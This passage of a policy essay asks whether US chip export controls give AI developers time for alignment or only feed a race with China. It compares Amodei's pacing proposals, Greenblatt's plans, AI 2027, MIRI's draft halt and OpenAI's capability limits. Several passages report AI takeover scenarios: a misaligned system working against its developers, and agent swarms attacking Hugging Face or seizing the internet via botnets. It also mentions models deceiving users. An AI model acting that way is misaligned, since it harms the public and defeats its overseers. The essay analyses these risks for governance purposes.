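In his September essay, Amodei blames commercial incentives for a possible "race to the bottom" and wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits. He argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for alignment while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. That companies would keep their commercial advantage follows from the model, since companies that slow down equally stay in the same order. The United States would stay ahead of China only if its lead were long enough, and this is where the chip controls matter.

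### The legal risk of agreeing to slow down

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less. AsiaOne's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company in California on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. They also claim that slower progress makes a subscription worth less, and they cite the employees' July statement as an early sign of coordination.

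It is doubtful whether three public endorsements of an essay amount to an agreement. The plaintiffs object to companies privately agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. The law thus leaves each company free to slow down while its rivals carry on, which is the option that hurts it most.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", in the headline's words. That criticism resembles the Chinese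 complaint that talk of danger protects the leading companies from competition.

Others in Washington were just as suspicious. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Senator Josh Hawley, who wants mandatory testing, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' request a ruse.

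Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. Courts already allow competitors to work together when the benefits to competition outweigh the harm. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department would challenge a particular plan. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that hurt competitors.

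Another expert pointed to a harder problem, a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. If judges applied the same reasoning to AI, companies defending an agreement to slow down would have to show that it was good for competition, even if it made a catastrophe less likely.

Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests. That is probably true of much ordinary safety work, such as sharing methods for testing whether a model deceives its users, which doesn't obviously reduce competition. A promise not to start a large training run before March would more clearly limit competition, and that is the kind of promise that would turn a lead over China into time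 for alignment.

Congress could avoid the problem by requiring the delay, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It had passed no such law by December 2026. The White House accord did not require a delay either. Its terms were to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves", according to Basu's summary in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

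### What if safety is cheap?

The length of a lead matters much less if safety hardly slows a company down. Scott Alexander worked through the costs of safety rules in a 2025 Astral Codex Ten post on whether they would make America lose to China. He mainly considered the rules in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. He estimated that America had about ten times as much compute as China, which he thought was worth a lead of one or two years.

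Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, had budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work, which is 0.1% of the minimum $25 billion cost of training a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would make the real figure about ten times higher, or 1%, and he added another 1% for the next round of laws. With that 2% lost, an American model that could have been ten times the size of China's best would still be about 9.8 times the size.

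If developers quadruple their compute every year, losing 2% of it sets them back about five days. Alexander contrasts this loss with selling China more advanced chips, which by the estimates he cites could cut the American compute advantage to about two times. At the same growth rate, a fall from ten times to two would shorten the American lead by nearly 14 months. He found it odd that some of the people most worried that safety rules would help China supported the chip sales.

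*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, by Rohit Krishnan, who writes Strange Loop Canon, accepts most of these points but not the conclusion. Krishnan's main objection is that the burden of compliance spreads through the whole company. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but he thinks it slows the business by far more than that, because people wait for approvals, avoid projects that might cause trouble, and perhaps go to work somewhere else. Rules also tend to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the September 11 attacks. If AI is about to start improving itself and China is close behind, this lost speed could matter enormously.

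The mechanism is real, but the Facebook example doesn't show how large the effect is. Krishnan doesn't estimate how much faster Facebook would move without its lawyers, and he grants that the company presumably thinks they are worth it. If safety rules slowed all of a developer's research by 10%, the developer would lose a little over a month every year, which is serious against a lead of four to eight months. With a 1% slowdown, it would lose about four days a year.

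SB 53 has since provided a weak test. METR estimated that, with the law in force, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The law may have slowed Anthropic, but by much less than AI sped up its researchers' work.

Both writers are discussing rules on disclosure, testing and reporting. Neither shows that a developer could delay its next model by six months with little disadvantage. Alexander says stronger rules might one day slow American AI substantially, and he thinks this could happen around the time China solves its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s. His argument supports safety laws but complicates the claim that chip controls provide time for alignment work, since measures that barely slow development don't need a long lead.

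### Should safety advocates talk about winning?

Alexander says in a footnote that he accepts the idea of a race for the sake of argument. By the end of the post he writes that people who worry about AI safety "actually want to win the race with China". Mowshowitz had made a similar appeal in May 2025, telling officials who put winning first to at least try to win. He also argued that somewhat more work on alignment and security would help the United States in the race, because people would find AI easier to use and trust.

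The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in a comment under Zvi's post, called this "jumping down the slippery slope". He described people who think in abstractions and conclude that two rival countries will inevitably race. When one country fails to race properly, they are almost offended and explain how to do it better. Ngo said he feels similarly about shopkeepers who charge less than they could, as though reaching the market price were a goal in itself. He also told an old joke about an engineer in the French Revolution who tells his executioners what is wrong with the guillotine, even though they freed the two prisoners before him because it jammed.

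Ngo's examples included Aschenbrenner's essay Situational Awareness and tests of dangerous capabilities, which safety researchers build and AI companies can use to improve their models. His case is stronger against the essay than against the tests, because a government that can't measure what a model can do will struggle to decide when to slow down.

Mowshowitz's defenders can say that officials believed in the race long before he wrote to them, and that companies would have invoked China even if safety advocates had kept quiet. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen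 Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, the bill Newsom later vetoed, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for the 2025 AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

Safety advocates take a risk when they argue for chip controls by talking about a race with China. Lobbyists have used the same language against laws that would let American companies slow down together. An advocate who uses it to win an official's support for chip controls also strengthens that official's best argument against restraint at home. Under Trump, the advocates did not even get the controls they wanted, because he licensed sales of the H200 chip to China.

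In the race model, campaigning for chip controls could have another drawback, because a rival's enmity matters as much as the lead. If a campaign lengthened the lead over China from 0.2 to 0.25 but raised the Chinese rival's enmity from 0.8 to 1, the limit on safety would stay at 0.25. Nobody has measured whether American talk of winning raises Chinese enmity. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the Action Plan came out in July 2025. A Chinese participant there pointed to the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance and said it made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails.

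## Western safety proposals tested against the charge

The Chinese charge of racing hits a safety proposal only if two things are true. The proposal has to rely on time bought by chip controls, and it has to leave American developers free to spend that time on stronger systems. Four questions help to tell which Western proposals are exposed:

- Does it need compute denial?
- Does it bind the lead to safety work, so that a developer who is ahead must use some of the time for alignment?
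- Who enforces that?
- Does it offer China anything?

The question about China matters because several of the proposals can't work without Chinese agreement.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 and proposed three steps, which he said need not come strictly in order. In the first, frontier companies would embed outside evaluators from groups such as METR and give them roughly the access of an employee. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training methods and finished models. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law is an obstacle. In the third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian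 governments, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

He wanted developers to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, rather than halt training. He believed that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei also wants to deny China compute. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes him asking Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" and reports that he also asked for a crackdown on smuggling and remote access. He predicted that these measures would significantly widen the American lead over three to five years. He needs that lead because he thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount they are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, as *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains.

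These figures are hard to fit together. The American lead in released models is about four to eight months. If developers used up all of it and kept no margin, they would have four to eight months for alignment, well short of a year or two. A slowdown that also slowed China would stretch the lead:

longest delay = lead ÷ (1 − months China loses per month of American delay)

If China lost half a month for every month of American delay, a four-month lead would allow eight months of delay and an eight-month lead would allow 16. Only the upper half of that range reaches a year, and the United States would have no lead left afterwards. Two years of delay would require a 12-month lead, the bottom of the range that Anthropic hopes to lock in. With a smaller lead, Amodei would need China's agreement for a delay that long.

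A lead that grows over three to five years would also come too late to allow more caution in the coming year. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The larger lead could help later, since he expects the possible damage to keep growing. But the time he needs most urgently has to come from the lead that American companies already have, and they could start using that time for caution without any new chip rule.

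In September Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Evaluators make a company's other promises easier to check, which is a real step toward credible commitment, but they don't oblige it to delay anything. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who saw Anthropic cutting corners could report it, but Anthropic could still carry on.

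### Part 2 and the five principles

In November Amodei went some way toward meeting that objection. He outlined a federal law with five elements, much of which Lifland quotes and answers point by point:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or begins using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
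- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would run mandatory tests.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** The law would impose the wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.
- **Pacing.** Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

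The government could stop a release, and even training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and wants companies to remain open to lawsuits even if they comply with the federal law.

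If Congress passed such a law, it would answer most of the charge. The waiting period would apply to every American frontier company, so obeying it would not put a company behind its American competitors. An agency could order a longer wait as the danger grew, so developers would no longer decide by themselves how much of their lead to use. The wait alone would not make companies do alignment work, but it would remove one of their main reasons for not doing it.

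Amodei calls his principles an "early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", but he is much more specific on China. Mowshowitz lists three bills he wants Congress to pass, MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security, all about chips or the machines that make them. If Congress passed only what was ready, it would tighten the controls and leave the safety duties for later. The Chinese charge is strongest here, because Amodei backs controls now and hopes for safety duties later, and he does not make his support for one depend on the other.

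Amodei can fairly answer that Congress decides the order, and that a company can show in other ways what it would do with the time the controls buy. Anthropic has already admitted evaluators, adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment, and delayed a training run. Amodei also wants the controls for military reasons, so he would presumably support them even if Congress rejected every safety duty. But he could then no longer defend them as a way to give developers time for alignment.

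Neither essay offers China much. Amodei's third step is to seek coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed the new channel for reporting AI incidents. In Part 2 he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. A freeze would put both countries under the same rule, but it would also keep the United States ahead unless China caught up first.

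### Western critics who make the same charge

Four days before Amodei's first essay, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (posts reproduced in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

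Coxon makes the racing complaint but rejects the profit complaint. He says that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives often tone this down in public. His accusation doesn't depend on China. If he is right that companies race even when this frightened, a longer lead over Chinese developers might change very little.

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry can restrain itself when restraint is against its interests. He observed that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei's proposal for a binding law suggests that he partly shares Karpf's doubts about self-regulation, though not his view of Anthropic's motives.

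Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei warns that AI may escape human control when writing about safety, then describes the same systems as obedient tools a government could use to dominate democracies when writing about China, and that these descriptions are incompatible. If AI is as hard to control as Amodei fears, the country that builds it first may not control it. Bauschard worries that "we must beat China" will become a reason to speed up work on systems that nobody has made safe.

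Amodei could reply that control is difficult but possible for a careful developer, so it is important that careful developers are ahead. This position is consistent, but it depends on the leaders being careful, which Chinese critics doubt.

*The twilight of tech unilateralism*, from the newsletter Programmable Mutter, identifies four beliefs behind the policy of denying China chips: that competition with China matters more than anything else, that artificial general intelligence is close, that whoever gets there first will probably win, and that control of the chips is America's great advantage. It lists Amodei, Sullivan and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, among those who hold them. None of these beliefs is about alignment, so someone who held all four would have good reasons to slow China down but none to slow America down.

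A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler, defends Trump's loosening of the chip controls on safety grounds. The writer argues that if superintelligence may be near, the right response is an immediate international pause, and that hostile measures reduce the trust a pause would need. Denying China compute, in the writer's view, makes sense only to someone who is very confident that American superintelligence will turn out well and less confident about a Chinese one. The writer calls confidence in superintelligence built by a liberal democracy "wholly unfounded".

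That standard is too strict for supporters of the controls. They can believe that American superintelligence would probably be very dangerous and still think a few extra months would make it slightly less so. They can also think a joint pause is unlikely and prefer to prepare for failure. But this defence, too, requires developers to spend some of those months on safety work.

### Greenblatt's Plans A to D

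Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, sorts responses to misaligned AI by how much political will they require. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) estimates how long each would leave for safety work:

- In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years, with a slow and controlled transition to very powerful AI.
- In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years.
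- In Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. With so little time, it would aim to hand work over to AI systems quickly and perhaps messily.
- In Plan D, institutions give little support, and a small team inside a company does what it can with limited compute.

There is also a Plan E, with even less political will.

The buying-time argument belongs under Plan B, which assumes that a lead of one to three years goes to safety. Chip controls could supply part of that lead, but a government would also have to make sure that companies used it for safety work. Denying China chips is the easier of the two tasks, because it puts most of the burden on a foreign rival. A government that did only that would have Plan B's lead without its safety work.

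Plan C depends on a company's lead over its nearest competitor that won't slow down, and chip controls help only if that competitor is Chinese. Only the company itself enforces Plan C, so the charge applies to any company that says it will use its lead to slow down and then doesn't. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises draft advice for a responsible company in this position, which outsiders can at least compare with the company's conduct.

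Chip controls do almost nothing for a safety team in Plan D, because the team's time depends on how fast its own company moves, not on how far behind China is.

In Greenblatt's terms, Chinese critics accuse Americans of using Plan B to justify chip controls while carrying out Plan D. This described most of the period since 2022 fairly well. By late 2026, OpenAI had shelved a finished model and Anthropic had moved engineers to alignment, so the leading companies were probably between C and D. They were still far from B, which requires government action.

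### The slowdown ending of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, is a fictional account of the next few years. It says the team first wrote an ending in which the race continues, then added a more hopeful one based on roughly the same premises. It describes much of the work as guesswork.

In the story, the American company OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. China is only a few months behind, although a shortage of chips has held it back. In 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system is misaligned and may be working against them. A small committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In the racing ending, the committee keeps using it, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

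In the slowdown ending, the committee accepts losing some of its lead. It restricts the suspect system and brings in outside alignment researchers. They confirm the problem, shut the system down, return to an older model and train new ones whose reasoning people can read. Meanwhile, the US government takes chips from OpenBrain's American competitors and gives them to OpenBrain. This keeps the company competitive with China despite the delay and removes the American rivals that might have overtaken it.

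Both endings begin with the same chip controls and the same lead, and the committee's vote determines which one follows. This illustrates the Chinese critics' point unusually clearly, and it comes from people who would like the lead to be used for safety. The controls give the committee a choice it might not have had otherwise, but they don't push it toward the careful option. No law requires the committee to slow down, and its members know that China is close behind.

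The slowdown also starts only after researchers catch a system behaving dangerously. Without that evidence, the committee would have had no particular reason to give up any of its lead. China has no part in the decision, and it makes a deal with the US only late in the story, after the two countries' AI systems have become powerful enough to negotiate it.

The charge therefore applies partly to this ending. The developers do use their lead to work on safety, but only because a few people choose to. In the story, a few different votes would have produced the other ending.

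### The AI Futures Project's proposals

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since published policy proposals, including a guest post by Marsh. *Early US policy priorities for AGI* labels its plans A to D much as Greenblatt does and also calls Plan B "burn the lead". Under Plan B, the US government would build a lead of at least a year, longer than the present gap, and use it up on alignment research done largely by AI. It would coordinate with willing developers and sabotage unwilling ones, including Chinese projects.

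Marsh thinks Plan A would at least halve the existential risk compared with Plan B. He also thinks Plan A is the least likely of the four plans and that C or D is the most likely.

Marsh says that people who talk about burning a lead have varying opinions of chip controls, and he lists the controls among the policies he has little confidence in. A longer lead could let the United States spend more of its resources on safety without falling behind. But if China wanted a deal and Washington did not, a longer lead could make Washington even less willing to agree.

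He is more confident about two measures that would help each country check on the other without requiring the United States to deny China anything. One is a registry of where advanced chips are and who owns them. The other is equipment that restricts a data centre to running approved models, so that a company could keep serving customers during an agreement but could not secretly train a new system.

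The AI Futures Project also drew up options for slowing American developers by law, after a week or so of brainstorming in the summer of 2026:

- The government could temporarily ban improvements to frontier models, including unreleased ones. The group regards this as a stopgap.
- It could fix how companies use their compute. They might have to devote at least 70% to outside customers and 25% to safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable.
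- It could allow AI research to use only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- It could cap the risk each company may create, with outside assessors estimating the danger.

The fixed shares bind developers to safety work more directly than anything in Amodei's essays. A company would have to spend a quarter of its compute on safety whether its lead was two months or two years. To stop companies from passing off capability work as safety research, the group would make them publish most of the code and results. A company that cheated would then be sharing capability work it had paid for with its competitors. The group would start the safety share at about 5%, in case the rule worked badly.

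The risk cap is harder to enforce, because nobody has a reliable way to measure the chance of a catastrophe. The group's illustrative limit is about 1% per company per month. For three companies over 17 months, the combined chance of a disaster would be

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.40, or 40%

The group itself calls this limit enormously high. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight-hours.

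None of these options strictly requires denying China compute, though chip controls might allow stricter rules. If the rules came first, they would already apply during any extra months the controls provided. That would reverse the order in which Amodei's requests are likely to become law and remove most of the charge's force. The remaining objection is that Congress has not adopted any of these options.

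Lifland would also go further than Amodei by having the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would have American developers resume only if that failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Washington would also wait until then to try to slow China down, whereas Amodei asks for the controls from the start.

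Much of the disagreement between Lifland and Amodei is about how long alignment will take. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will require many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead could provide even if the government spent every month of it on safety. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help a great deal. If he is right, the lead could supply a meaningful share of the time needed, and how Americans spend it is very important.

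The group's preferred plan therefore does not rely on a national lead. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to ban runaway progress driven by automated AI research, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe the intervening years as a cautious decade for solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. Thomas Larsen, a member of the group, wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

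*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a deal under which data centres that train frontier models would publish their methods, and companies in several countries could reach comparable capability. If the deal broke down, each country would lose the computing power it had added since signing, for example through kill switches controlled by its rival.

The racing charge doesn't apply to this plan, because neither country would have a large lead to misuse. Chinese companies could reach the same level as American ones, so the plan offers China much more than Amodei does, but it would be much harder to win support for in Washington. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, made the more modest proposal that the two governments use their September 2026 dialogue to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, without expecting a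 treaty.

### OpenAI's agreed limits

On November 30, 2026, the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies limit how far their systems may surpass people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety measures grew and as people became more capable.

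Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their argument that even perfectly aligned AI, if it is vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control".

Under a limit on capability, unlike a limit on speed, a company that reached the ceiling first could go further only by doing enough safety work to show that its safeguards worked. This requirement doesn't depend on chip controls. But if Chinese developers stayed outside the agreement, American companies could wait only until those developers caught up, so chip controls would determine how long the limit could last.

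Companies could still race below the ceiling. If they set the first limit well above their current models, they could keep competing at full speed for some time. Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Landymore's joke about Altman's worry that AI was moving too fast, "If only there was someone who could do something about it", makes the same point as the Chinese critics.

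Companies would also need an agreed way to measure how close they were to the ceiling. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as though it were choosing at random among ten words. A better model gives the right words higher probabilities and so has a lower perplexity.

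Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures on this measure and offered to cooperate, but he objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit based on it to push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. That can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay below the limit and still build a more dangerous system.

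The charge partly applies to OpenAI's proposal. The proposal would make each increase in capability conditional on safety work, which few other industry proposals do. But it relies on companies to agree on the limits, measure themselves honestly and stop when they reach those limits, and no company is yet required to do any of this.

### Proposals for an international halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, argues that no country could build superintelligence safely with current methods, however long its lead. In November 2025 its researchers drafted an international agreement that would stop countries from trying. Lifland lists it as "Plan S" among the deals he would want Washington to negotiate.

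Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations and research that brings superintelligence closer. The limit on training runs is a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The 30,000-chip cluster that would need 96 days to cross Biden's threshold would reach MIRI's limit in about 23 hours. Members would have to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, and inspectors would check what the chips were doing.

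The charge of racing does not apply to MIRI's plan, which would withhold chips from countries that refuse to join rather than from China as such. If China signed, it would face the same limits as the US. It would not have to trust American companies to use a lead well, because they could not legally use it to train stronger AI.

Such an agreement has different difficulties. MIRI's researchers admit that the political will for it doesn't exist yet, and that new training methods could make its limits less effective. A country might also hide chips or research. Amodei objects to a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and only a very well enforced halt would remove that fear. American companies would lose a lead they have spent hundreds of billions of dollars to build.

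The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, one of China's most eminent computer scientists. The charge does not apply to the statement, which does not mention chips, a lead in AI, the US or China. But the statement also does not specify who would enforce the ban, and a government could endorse it without changing its policy.

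### The proposals compared

The table presents each proposal as its supporters describe it. By December 2026 no country had made any of them law, and only Anthropic's voluntary steps were in effect. "Plan A" refers to both Greenblatt's version and the one in *AI 2040*.

| Proposal | Needs compute denial? | Binds the lead to safety work? | Who enforces it? | What does China get? | Does the charge land? |
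|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's two essays | Yes | Only if Congress passes the safety duties | Anthropic now, a federal agency later | Talks, while the controls stay | Hardest |
| Plan B | Probably | Assumed, and the hardest part to achieve | US government | Nothing, or sabotage | Hard, if only the controls materialise |
| Plan C | Only if the nearest rival is Chinese | By the company's choice | The company | Nothing | Partly |
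| "AI 2027" slowdown | It is part of the background | Yes, after a vote | A small committee | A late deal | Partly |
| AI Futures Project's domestic rules | No, though a longer lead allows stricter rules | Yes | Regulators and outside auditors | Nothing directly | Barely, once in force |
| OpenAI's agreed limits | Not if Chinese developers join | Yes, at each limit | The companies | Equal limits, if included | Partly |
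| Plan A | No | No large lead remains | Both governments | Comparable capability | Misses |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Only against countries that refuse to join | Nobody may use a lead to train stronger models | Member governments | Equal limits | Misses |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No | Nobody may use a lead to build superintelligence | Not specified | An equal ban | Misses |

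## What follows if the time is spent on racing

If the critics are right that American developers use nearly all of the time gained from chip controls to build stronger systems, that could support three conclusions, each of which needs a further premise.

| Conclusion | Extra premise it needs | What it implies for chip policy |
|---|---|---|
| Controls do nothing for safety | Developers would have done just as much safety work with a shorter lead | Decide for military or commercial reasons alone |
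| Controls make safety worse | They do some separate harm that outweighs any safety work they allow | Loosen them or trade them away |
| Controls need safety duties attached | A law could make developers use the time for safety, and the time would help | Keep them and pass the law |

The charge is about what companies do while the controls are in force, but whether the controls help depends on what the companies would have done without them. Suppose the controls lengthen a company's lead from four months to ten, and the company spends one month of the ten on safety. If it would have spent a month on safety with the shorter lead too, the controls added no safety work. If it would have spent none, they added a month of it, even though the company spent most of its lead racing.

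Wasting the time does not in itself make safety worse, so anyone who thinks the controls do has to identify another cause. Alarm about China might speed up American companies, or the controls might make China less careful or less willing to cooperate.

Attaching safety duties to the controls requires the fewest assumptions about the past, because a legal duty would work whether developers raced by choice or under pressure. But Congress would have to enact the duties, and it may not.

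Chinese critics rarely say which conclusion they want readers to draw. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) observes that the companies asking for a slowdown are expanding their computing power, releasing new models and preparing to go public faster than before, and warns that their talk about safety could lead to confrontation. This is closest to the view that controls make safety worse, but the article blames the talk more than the controls.

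### Would a shorter lead have meant more caution?

An advocate of controls can accept the charge and reply that American developers would have been even less careful with China close behind. In the race model, which uses invented numbers, the leader's safety halved when its Chinese rival drew as close as its American rival. The reply is plausible, but little evidence supports it. A longer lead does not seem to have caused the restraint of autumn 2026, and American companies might have shown less restraint or just as much if Chinese developers had been two months closer.

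The advocate can add that unspent time is still available. How long a saved lead lasts depends on how much the leader slows down. Suppose an American company is eight months ahead and drops to half of China's pace. It loses half a month of its lead every month, so China catches up after 16 months. In that time the company makes eight months' worth of progress at China's pace. If it drops only to three-quarters of China's pace, it has 32 months and makes 24 months' worth. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical analysis of agreements to restrain AI, shows more generally that a leader moving more slowly than the follower's own research loses its lead unless it finishes first. A company could therefore use a saved lead to move slowly through a dangerous stage, if the stage is short enough.

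The company would have to recognise that stage when it came. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, warned in December 2026 that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. A company that waits for clear danger before slowing down may start too late. It could reduce this problem and make its intentions easier to believe by announcing beforehand which capability would trigger a slowdown and how many months it would give up.

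### Do the controls make the rivalry worse?

The counterfactual reply compares a long lead with a short one and holds everything else fixed, but critics can object that the controls also change the rivalry. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls strengthen China's drive for AI capability because they deepen the shortages that motivate it. Lizzi Lee told ABC News that each country wants to prevent the other from establishing "a tech chokepoint" over it. According to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), some analysts already see chip controls as a form of pacing that the United States imposes only on China.

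If Chinese developers respond by cutting corners, the world could become less safe even if American developers used some of their lead well. Patell and Guest (2026) suggest in a footnote to *Demonstrating Restraint* that governments frightened by American AI might develop their own AI more and more recklessly to keep up.

Beijing published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 five years before the first chip rule, so the controls did not create that ambition. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, the shortage of chips is the most significant threat to that goal. The controls may have made Chinese leaders want powerful AI more while making it harder for them to build. While the shortage is severe, the combined effect could be to improve safety or to worsen it.

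The effect on cooperation is also uncertain. Thorbecke (2026) notes in a Bloomberg column, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, that official safety talks had stopped for two years before the governments said they would resume them. Yuyuan Tantian, the channel linked to China's state broadcaster, warned that such talks could become another attempt at containment. The September summit produced an incident channel and a dialogue, but by early December the status of both was unclear. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the November APEC summit in Shenzhen. According to Rhodium Group, Washington had issued its rule on remote access to chips days before Trump left for Shenzhen. The timing fits the view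 that controls crowd out cooperation, but nobody has shown that the rule prevented a meeting.

To conclude that the controls make safety worse, a critic would also have to show that China would have agreed to something valuable without them. The most valuable agreement would be a joint slowdown, and there is little sign that Beijing wants one on any terms now on offer.

### Would China race too?

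American officials and executives often answer criticism of their pace by pointing to China's. They have good evidence that influential Chinese advisers put development first. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, 2026, that "development is paramount". Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, quotes him as opposing restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another". Gong Ke, who directs an AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

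The panellists were responding to essays that Amodei and Altman had published two days earlier. Both executives said their companies had already slowed their internal work, in OpenAI's case "at a real competitive cost". This did not persuade the panellists that China should slow down too.

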